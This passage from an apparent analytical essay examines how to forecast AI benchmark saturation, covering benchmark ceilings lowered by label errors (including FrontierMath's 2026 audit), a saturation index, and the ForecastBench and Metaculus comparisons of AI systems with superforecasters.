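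The projected dates differ by less than eight months, largely because the post uses a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. An exponential never reaches infinity, so it gives no date. Extending the trend in b alone, until models lose reliability with length as slowly as the measured testers do, gives roughly 2029. A statistical comparison strongly favoured the hyperbola, but it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and according to the post, the result depends heavily on which models are included.

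The crossing length also becomes meaningless when the two curves are nearly parallel. The value of b was −0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5 and −0.38 for humans, so the formula divides by almost zero and gives 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The same model's crossing length is 36 minutes when it is compared with testers who succeed on half of 16-hour tasks. The huge figure does support the modest conclusion that Claude Opus 4.5 was at least as reliable as METR's actual testers over most of the range they covered.

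A commenter on the post objects that b has followed no consistent trend from model to model, and asks what a 50% chance of completing a year-long task would mean for a person. The reply is that b has risen significantly among OpenAI's models, though the post calls the trend noisy. The second point is harder to answer, because human reliability on long projects depends on how much time the testers allow. Someone who misses a one-year deadline may finish in 14 months.

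Human reliability is the better threshold for a claim that AI matches people, provided the forecast states which people and how often they succeed. A fixed standard is better for a claim that AI can take over a task. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. If people fail at such work most of the time, an employer gains little from a model that fails slightly less often.

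## Finding the highest score a test allows

Unlike a time horizon, which can grow without limit, a percentage score has a ceiling, and errors in the answer key often lower that ceiling below 100%. The human score is a poor substitute for this ceiling as the upper limit L of a logistic curve, because people get less than half of the attainable points on some tests.

### From the human score to the maximum

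Mercor, a company that recruits experts and builds AI tests, measured such a gap in accounting (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). It hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. They did four month-end closing tasks. Each task required searching a company's files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

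OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. By October 2026 several models were at or near 100%, so models went from the human average to the maximum in at most about a year and a half. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI help improves accountants' work, but dropped the plan because a model's perfect score left no room for improvement.

The accountants scored low partly because of how the tasks were built. The task writers wanted models to fail, so they added interdependent requirements, and a single overlooked number could ruin a result. They expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Barton notes that the tasks cover what models are best at, such as following detailed instructions, and leave out dealing with clients. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can replace accountants. Mercor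 also has a commercial interest, since it sells ready-made data and gains if AI developers conclude that they need harder tests. But the result still shows that a test can have a human average of 37% and a ceiling of 100%.

FrontierMath seems to show a similar gap. On Tiers 1–3, its main set of problems, Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives a human range of 30–50%. In October 2025, the best single run Epoch AI had seen scored 29%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% by 12 June 2026.

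| Test | Human score | When models reached it | Score near the maximum | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor's accounting tasks | 37% (average) | Spring 2025 | 100% by October 2026 | At most about 18 months |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 30–50% | After October 2025 | 87% in June 2026 | Less than 8 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7% (lower expert score) | September 2024 | 92% in December 2025 | 15 months |

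A forecaster who assumed that a test was saturated once AI reached the human score would have been wrong by months in each case, and by more than a year on the accounting tasks. The FrontierMath interval is the least reliable of the three because Epoch AI corrected a large part of the test between the two scores.

Scores are even higher on Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems, but it has no human baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025.

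### How label errors lower the ceiling

A label error is a test item whose official answer is wrong or whose question has no single right answer. If the official answer is wrong, a system that always answers correctly loses the point. If two answers are equally good and the key accepts only one, the system gets the point about half the time. The ceiling is then roughly

ceiling = 1 − w − a/2

where w is the share of items with a wrong official answer and a is the share with two good answers. A test of 1,000 questions with 60 wrong answers and 40 ambiguous questions has a ceiling of 92%.

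Faulty grading programs also lower the highest score a test allows. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the problems models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software problems, had tests that rejected working code.

On a flawed test, a model can outscore careful people without knowing the subject better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 official answers are wrong. An expert answers 95% of the 900 sound questions correctly, and also answers the 100 flawed ones correctly but gets no credit for them. The expert's score is 855, or 85.5%. A model gets only 92% of the sound questions right, which is 828, but it matches the wrong official answer on 40 of the flawed ones. It scores 86.8% and appears to have passed the expert.

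A model can match wrong answers in the answer key if its training data includes the test, or if it has learned the same common mistake that the question writer made. It can also match them by luck. On a question with four options, a model that guesses will pick the key's wrong answer a quarter of the time, while an expert who knows the right answer never will. With enough of these matches, a model can exceed the ceiling, so a score above the estimated ceiling is a reason to look for leaked answers or redo the estimate.

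Models are unlikely to guess the answers to FrontierMath problems, which are large numbers or complex mathematical objects with less than a 1% chance of a correct guess (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Leaks are a more realistic worry, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has most of the solutions. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. The samples are small enough for chance to explain both differences, so these results give no clear sign of leaked answers.

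### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath also shows how badly a benchmark's makers can misjudge its ceiling. When it launched in November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20, a rate similar to that of other major benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI cited an original estimate of 7%. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but allowed for 10% to be cautious.

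According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, OpenAI came across more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began an independent audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for possible faults, and mathematicians then rechecked them one by one. According to a notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of the flags were probably valid. The final count was higher, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes in the corrected version, released on 12 June.

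| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The ranking of the models stayed similar, Epoch AI reported, but scores rose across the board.

The audit left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, or 57%. The ceiling of version 1 was therefore 57% if every error made its problem impossible to get right, and 67% if only a third of the problems had fatal errors. A forecaster who trusted the cautious estimate of 10% would have set L at 90% and calculated a date for reaching 70%, a score that was probably unattainable on version 1.

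The correction also makes it hard to say how much models improved between GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% and Claude Fable 5's 87%. Suppose all of GPT-5.4 Pro's correct answers were to the 57% of problems that had no errors. It then solved 50/57 of those, or about 88%. If it did equally well on the repaired problems, its score on version 2 would be about the same as Claude Fable 5's. This is an extreme case, because some of the errors may not have stopped a model from getting the official answer. But without scores for the same model on both versions, we can't tell how much of the 37-point rise was progress.

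The same doubt applies to the human range of 30–50%, which comes from a competition that used version 1 problems. If those problems had errors at the same rate and all the errors were fatal, the range would become roughly 52–87% on a corrected test. The average team, at the lower end, would still score far below the best model, but the pooled answers of eight teams, at the upper end, would match it. FrontierMath therefore provides weaker evidence than the accounting study does that people score far below the ceiling.

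### Estimating a ceiling

The most direct method is to have experts recheck a random sample of items and subtract the percentage of faulty ones from 100%. If they find 5 faulty items in 100, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 1% to 9%. Sampling error of that size can't explain why FrontierMath's estimated error rate rose from 5% to 42%, so its early reviewers probably overlooked most of the errors. If both reviews counted the same kinds of error, the first caught about one in eight, although the set of problems also changed between reviews.

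Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught a third of the errors that the first one found. If that reviewer also caught a third of all errors, there are about 60 in total. The two found 40 between them, so they both missed about 20. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for anyone to notice.

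AI screening makes it affordable to check every item, as Epoch AI did. But a model is least likely to flag an error it would make itself. Such errors stay in the answer key, where they raise the model's score.

Agreement between annotators works better on tests that ordinary people can take. Suppose each answer in the key comes from one annotator, and other annotators then answer the same questions. The annotators all agree on 80% of the items and split 60 to 40 on the other 20%. A system does best by always giving the more popular answer, which matches the key on 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 92% of the items. If the key is a majority vote, the ceiling is higher, because the majority's answer is easier to predict than one person's.

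This method measures consistency, so it can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. Disagreement caused by careless annotators or incomplete instructions, like those for the word-meaning test WiC, can also look like a flaw in the test.

An item can be solved if anyone has answered it correctly, so the share of such items is a lower limit on the test's ceiling. A pooled human score, which counts every item that at least one person solved, is usually too high to serve as a threshold but does provide this limit. The pooled score on the harder ARC puzzles is 98.8%, so the ceiling there is at least that high. Model scores also set a lower limit if there is no sign of leaked answers or lucky guesses. One curve fitted to GPQA Diamond scores gave an upper limit of 92%, but OpenAI has since reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

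### Running models many times

When k is large, a model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, shows how much of the test is within its reach. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath and did a similar analysis of 16 runs by ChatGPT Agent, which could also search the web.

| Number of runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
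| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

Earlier studies suggested that each doubling of the number of runs adds the same amount, in which case the share would eventually approach 100%. Here each doubling added about one point less than the one before. GPT-5's last doubling added 1.5 points, so the next should add about 0.5 and later ones nothing. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

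A model that fails a problem 132 times may still be able to solve it. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

Next, Epoch AI pooled all 127 runs in its records and found that the many models tested had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems (57%) at least once. ChatGPT Agent had gained 4 points in its last doubling, and its gains were shrinking by a point per doubling, which left 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points to come. Adding those 6 points and about one more for GPT-5 brought the total to 64%. Epoch AI guessed that all the other models together might add another 6 points, for a limit of 70% for the models of that time. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 points to errors in the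 test and 20 to problems that were too hard.

That division was probably wrong. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems, the same share that the audit later left unchanged. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the two sets of problems may not be the same. But if the ceiling of version 1 was between 57% and 67%, most of the problems that looked too hard were broken. Repeated runs can't distinguish broken problems from those that are too hard, because a model fails both every time. Epoch AI had meant 70% as a limit on the models, but it was a better estimate of version 1's ceiling than the 90% implied by the error rate.

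Later models stayed below this limit for less than eight months. Epoch AI had projected that a single run would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 passed 70% in June, but on the corrected test.

Tier 4 was a second test of the method, and models exceeded the limit even sooner. Models had solved 13 of its 48 private problems, or 27%, before GPT-5.2 Pro took the test. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, that model solved 15 in one run, including 4 that no model had solved before, which raised the pooled total to 17, or 35%. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38% by itself. By September 2026, 量子位 reports, models had solved every remaining Tier 4 problem at least once, although Epoch AI's website had said that some might resist AI for decades. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said the model's solution was close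 to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

A pooled score is therefore a reasonable guide to what the next record model might achieve in one run, but not to the highest score the test allows. It also helps explain new records. Models had already solved 11 of the 15 problems that GPT-5.2 Pro answered correctly, so most of its score reflected greater reliability, and the other four answers showed new ability.

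### Tests whose answers nobody knows

Epoch AI's newer mathematics tests have no answer key that could be wrong. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Translating a problem into Lean can still introduce errors, and AI wrote 18 of the 68 translations.

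GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%) with one attempt at each and a budget of $300 per attempt. Four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised the total to 5 (7%), at a cost of more than $220,000.

The ceiling of this test is unknown and depends on the budget. Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines long in Lean. A model might find a correct proof but run out of money before the computer can check it. A forecaster can't set L from an answer key, and the 7% is only a lower limit for larger budgets.

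### An index based on the spread of scores

Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, instead of estimating the ceiling from the answer key, and check whether the top five models can still be told apart. The accounting tasks illustrate one of their reasons for leaving out human scores, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 both scored above the human average but were about 31 points apart.

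Their saturation index starts with the standard error of a score s on a test of n items:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n^α)

The exponent α controls how much the size of the test counts. With α = 1 this is the usual formula for sampling error. The default is α = 0.5, which replaces the number of items with its square root. The next steps combine the errors of the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, divide the gap between the scores by the result, and turn this ratio into an index between 0 and 1:

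SE_gap = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = e^(−R²)

If the five best models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth 90% on a test of 1,000 items. With the default setting, n^α is √1,000 = 31.6, and the error of the gap is

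√((0.94 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 31.6) = 0.068

or 6.8 points. R is 0.04 / 0.068 = 0.59, and S is e^(−0.35) = 0.71, which counts as high saturation. The other two rows show the same scores with different settings.

| α | Items counted | Error of the gap | R | Index S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38 points | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 (default) | 31.6 | 6.8 points | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 3.3 | 0.00002 |

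The same set of scores can therefore count as highly saturated or not saturated at all. The four-point gap is statistically significant by the usual test, because it is more than three times its standard error.

Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the usual formula would give the largest ones almost no error. Discounting size makes sense because a different prompt or a few label errors can also change scores, and those effects don't shrink as a test grows. But the square root is a compromise and isn't based on measurements of those effects.

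The default setting is also stricter on small tests than on large ones. The index reaches 0.7 when the gap is about 0.6 times the discounted error, which matches the usual 95% significance test when the benchmark has about 115 items. On a larger benchmark, the index can show high saturation even when the gap between the best model and the fifth is clearly significant, and on a smaller one it can show low saturation when the gap may be due to chance.

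The choice of α also made a large difference for the real benchmarks. When Akhtar and colleagues changed it from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category out of five. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. The finding that 29 of the 60 are saturated depends on the default value of α.

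Some of their other findings are more useful for choosing a test to forecast. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those over five years old compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions. The 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems, such as label errors or leaked answers, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also 21 months older on average.

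Akhtar and colleagues recommend using more items because larger tests had lower saturation. More items do make real differences easier to detect, but part of the result follows from the formula, which always gives a larger test a lower saturation index when the scores are the same.

A forecaster should fix α and the cut-off in advance. On the invented test with 1,000 questions, the default index is 0.02 at the start of year 3 and 0.97 a year later, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that saturation arrives in year 4. With α = 1, which uses the full test size, the index in year 4 is 0.44. That is below the cut-off of 0.7, even though chance could explain the gap between the top five models. A forecaster who uses the full test size would do better to drop the cut-off and check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

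The index can also be low for a test on which the best model has nearly reached the maximum score. The five scores in OpenAI's table for Tier 4 are 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2%. On 41 problems, the default index is only 0.18 because the fifth model is 24 points behind the first. Yet OpenAI calls Tier 4 saturated, and so does Epoch AI, according to 量子位. Both mean that the scores have come close to the maximum. In September 2026, Tier 4 was still informative for comparing those five models but not for extrapolating the record score, because the next model could solve at most one more problem than GPT-6 Astra.

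## Following one forecast to its outcome: AI and superforecasters

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, forecast that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026 it reported that several AI systems probably had done so already. The institute made its forecast by extending a straight line until it met a human score, so the outcome tests that method. It also shows that it can be hard to tell whether such a forecast came true.

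In the institute's test, ForecastBench, forecasters estimate the probability of future events. The answers can't leak, because nobody knows them when forecasters submit their predictions. Half the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated data. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

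### The Brier score and the human baseline

ForecastBench scores each prediction with the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two that don't. The scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, with an average of 0.163. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and perfect foresight gives 0. Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive, since giving 95% to something that doesn't happen costs 0.90. ForecastBench averages the dataset and market scores separately, and the overall score is the mean of the two.

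The human score comes from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on a set of 200 questions (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). Each received 20 questions at random and worked alone for roughly half the time. After that, they could see and discuss one another's predictions and answer more questions. The human answer to each question was the median prediction, from eight people on average. These medians scored 0.096, compared with 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.121 for the median of 500 members of the public.

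### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Questions from 2024 aren't a fair test of a model released in 2026, because its training data may include the outcomes. The model has to answer new questions, which may be easier or harder. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score, then adds back the average difficulty so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score.

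On market questions, the market's Brier score is the estimate of difficulty. If the market price is 70% and the event doesn't happen, the market scores 0.49. A forecaster who said 60% scores 0.36, so their adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. The negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of forecasters who answered overlapping sets. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on the old questions and a model, M, scored 0.13. On the new questions, M scores 0.17 and a newer model, N, scores 0.14. M's score worsened by 0.04, which suggests the new questions are harder by that much. Subtracting 0.04 from N's score gives 0.10, the same as the superforecasters' score.

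This reasoning assumes that M is as good a forecaster as before. If M does worse on the new questions only because its knowledge is out of date, the adjustment gives N too much credit. To limit this problem, the institute excludes models more than about a year old from the estimate. Comparing people in mid-2024 with a system in mid-2026 therefore requires a chain of comparisons across several generations of models, and each comparison can add error.

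### The forecast of October 2025

Karger and colleagues had already extrapolated from their first results, estimating that models would match superforecasters at a training compute of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the 95% interval covered a nearly 900-fold range, which is equivalent to more than seven years of growth if training compute doubles every nine months.

By October 2025 there were enough models to fit a trend over time. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, and the best scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Dividing the gap by the rate gives

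(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years

Counted from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, that is May 2026. The published date was six months later, in November 2026, because it came from a line fitted to all the record-setting models, and GPT-4.5 was better than the line. A line that falls by 0.016 a year and reaches 0.081 in November 2026 was at about 0.109 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 was ahead of that by 0.008, or half a year of progress. Starting from the latest record assumes that its lead over the trend will last. It is usually safer to use the fitted line, which treats the lead as luck.

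Bastani and colleagues also projected each type of question separately.

| Questions | Improvement a year | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.020 | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 |
| Market | 0.015 | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 |
| Overall | 0.016 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |

The overall date is later than the dates for both types, which would be impossible if all three lines described the same models. The overall score is the mean of the scores for the two types, so AI would match people overall by June 2026, when it would have matched them on both. The overall rate would also be 0.0175, halfway between the rates for the two types.

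The likely reason is that the lines run through different models. The Forecasting Research Institute's published code, *ForecastBench Stability Analysis*, draws a line through the models that held the record when they came out, for overall, dataset or market scores. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the best dataset score and GPT-4.5 had the best market score. Suppose one model scores 0.12 on dataset questions and 0.08 on market questions, and another scores 0.14 and 0.06. The best scores, 0.12 and 0.06, average 0.09, but each model averages 0.10. The overall date is when a single model will match people on the average of both question types, which can be later than the dates when different models match them on each type. The intervals are also so wide that chance could account for the five months.

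All three intervals describe how well a straight line fits the AI scores, but they treat the human score as exact. The original 95% interval for the superforecasters' score ran from 0.076 to 0.116. That is 0.020 either way, as much as the whole gap in October 2025. If AI scores improve by 0.016 a year, an error of that size moves the forecast date by 15 months. The difficulty adjustment should remove part of this error, because some of it comes from which questions the superforecasters happened to get.

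### The projection slipped before AI caught up

The institute updated its projection as new results came in. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, reported in March 2026 that the date had moved back to March 2027. They also introduced a new measure:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On this scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50%, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. The change didn't affect anyone's rank, but it moved the projected date by another two months, because a trend that is straight in one measure is curved in the other and a straight line fitted to each gives a different date.

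| Projection | Best AI | Superforecasters | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.101 | 0.081 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier score | 0.103 | 0.086 | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | 67.9% | 70.6% | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

Superforecasters expected an even later date. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, their median prediction for when AI would beat the benchmark was 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The median expert predicted 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

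In the table, the superforecasters' score worsens from 0.081 to 0.086, although they had made no new predictions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the market questions, explains a larger shift of the same kind. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 on the Brier Index. Their score relative to the market did not change, but the institute adds back the average difficulty of the questions, and harder recent questions had raised that average.

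AI scores shift in the same way, so they can still be compared with superforecasters' scores, but only with those from the same day. For example, the best AI market score in August was 76.6, one point above the superforecasters' score that month but 3.7 points below their score in April.

### What the institute reported in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. For each system, the institute calculated a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a value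 below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because a small or noisy sample can also produce one. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, and those 57 make up half of their overall score. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Other systems had caught up with them on dataset questions in May.

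The institute added that ForecastBench was not saturated, because AI may go on to exceed the superforecasters' score. The best achievable score is unknown because no one knows how predictable the events are. A perfect score of 0 would require certainty about every event.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed that AI could match expert forecasters, citing its results on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, lists a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two rounds of questions that had resolved before the test. The review considers results on resolved questions inconclusive and calls for live tournaments. Once an event is over, a search tool may return an article that reveals the outcome.

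### Did the forecast come true?

The July announcement came four months before the October forecast's central date of November 2026 and well inside its interval, so the forecast did well. It did better than the March 2026 revision, which put parity ten months after the announcement. But the forecast and the announcement were about slightly different things.

In October the institute predicted when the trend in the best AI scores would reach the human score. In July it reported that it couldn't detect a difference between the AI and human scores, which is an easier condition to meet. A system can meet it while still slightly behind, and will meet it sooner if the human score is noisier.

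The systems also differed. The models behind the October trend answered from a basic prompt, without access to news. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects predictions from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Bastani and colleagues had warned that such methods would probably beat their results. The forecast was fitted to plain models, so it turned out about right partly because more elaborate systems arrived. Similarly, the best public set-ups on SWE-bench Verified scored far higher than a simple one using the same model.

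The date AI caught up also depends on whether we use a system's release date or the date it was first ranked. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new system so that enough questions can resolve. The name of Cassi's entry includes the date 10 May 2026, and the entry first passed the superforecasters on market questions 50 days later, on 29 June. The trend line uses release dates, so the comparable date is May. That matches the crude calculation from GPT-4.5's score, though probably by luck.

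### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement within days. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can check several of its points.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly that AI systems keep improving while the human score is a snapshot from July 2024. The institute had already acknowledged this problem, writing that its statistical comparison "grows less reliable over time". Hatch says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the institute also confirmed to Good Judgment that the newer systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common. In 2024, people and models had answered the same questions, so an unusually hard question hurt both, and the test could detect a gap of 0.026 with p below 0.001. The comparison with newer systems lacks that advantage because the questions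 are different.

It is harder to say whether the old score understates or overstates superforecasters' skill. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, for example by using AI themselves, in which case AI has not yet caught up with them. The market adjustment could err the other way, because it is based on how much the 2024 superforecasters beat the market prices of their day. If prices have become more accurate since, a system that beats today's prices by the same margin is a better forecaster than the 2024 superforecasters were.

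Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although research shows that teams do better. This is only partly fair, because they could discuss the questions for roughly the second half of the nine days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes a stronger objection, that even a minimal job for a client has at least 16 superforecasters per question and lets them update their predictions as news arrives. The 2024 score is therefore probably worse than such a team could achieve. However, it is the score of the group's median prediction, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute post of October 2025 considered that unfair to a single model. This complaint applies less to Cassi, which also combines several predictions.

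Some superforecasters pointed out that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one may eventually pass the human score by chance. Something similar happened on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. By July, however, 17 entries ranked above them, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

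### Whether AI was copying the market

Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench's main leaderboard gives models the price of each market question from ten days before predictions are due. GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues reported this themselves and called it a shortcut that reveals little about ability. *Not So Fast* complains that the July announcement didn't mention it.

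Dominus measured how far copying would get a forecaster. The difficulty adjustment makes this possible, because it scores everyone against the market.

| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
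| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Most AI systems add nothing to the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. ForecastBench's own models were given the price and would have scored higher by repeating it. The objection is correct for these systems, and a trend in their market scores partly measures how well they learned to copy the price.

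Even copying up-to-date market prices would have left Cassi at least four points below its actual score, so copying doesn't explain its result. The superforecasters had also seen market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 on the Brier scale, with a 95% interval of 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, with an interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354. Neither lead is significant after a correction for testing 527 entries. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi, which the institute chose for its high score on the same leaderboard. The top score among several hundred entries usually reflects luck as well as skill, so Cassi's true lead over the market is probably smaller than measured.

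### Metaculus tests people afresh each season

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the ageing problem by having people and AI answer the same questions in the same weeks. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the version it ran from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their record on the site, had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them. AI bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' predictions. The bot team was the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the 99 questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's answer was the median of its members' predictions.

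If the event happens, the head-to-head score is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities the two teams gave to that outcome. Suppose the bots give the event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 75%, and it happens. The score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −22. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

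| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row is estimated from that p-value and is wide enough that either team could be several points better.

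A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In the two seasons of 2026, the difference was about 1% or less. These results support the institute's conclusion, and they come from people and AI tested at the same time.

The series would have been useless for predicting that result in mid-2025, because a straight line through the first four scores falls by 3.5 points a quarter, away from a tie. Testing people again each season keeps the threshold current, but the new questions and perhaps a stronger human team add noise to the trend. ForecastBench's fixed human score made a trend easier to see and a forecast possible, but the comparison gets weaker every year.

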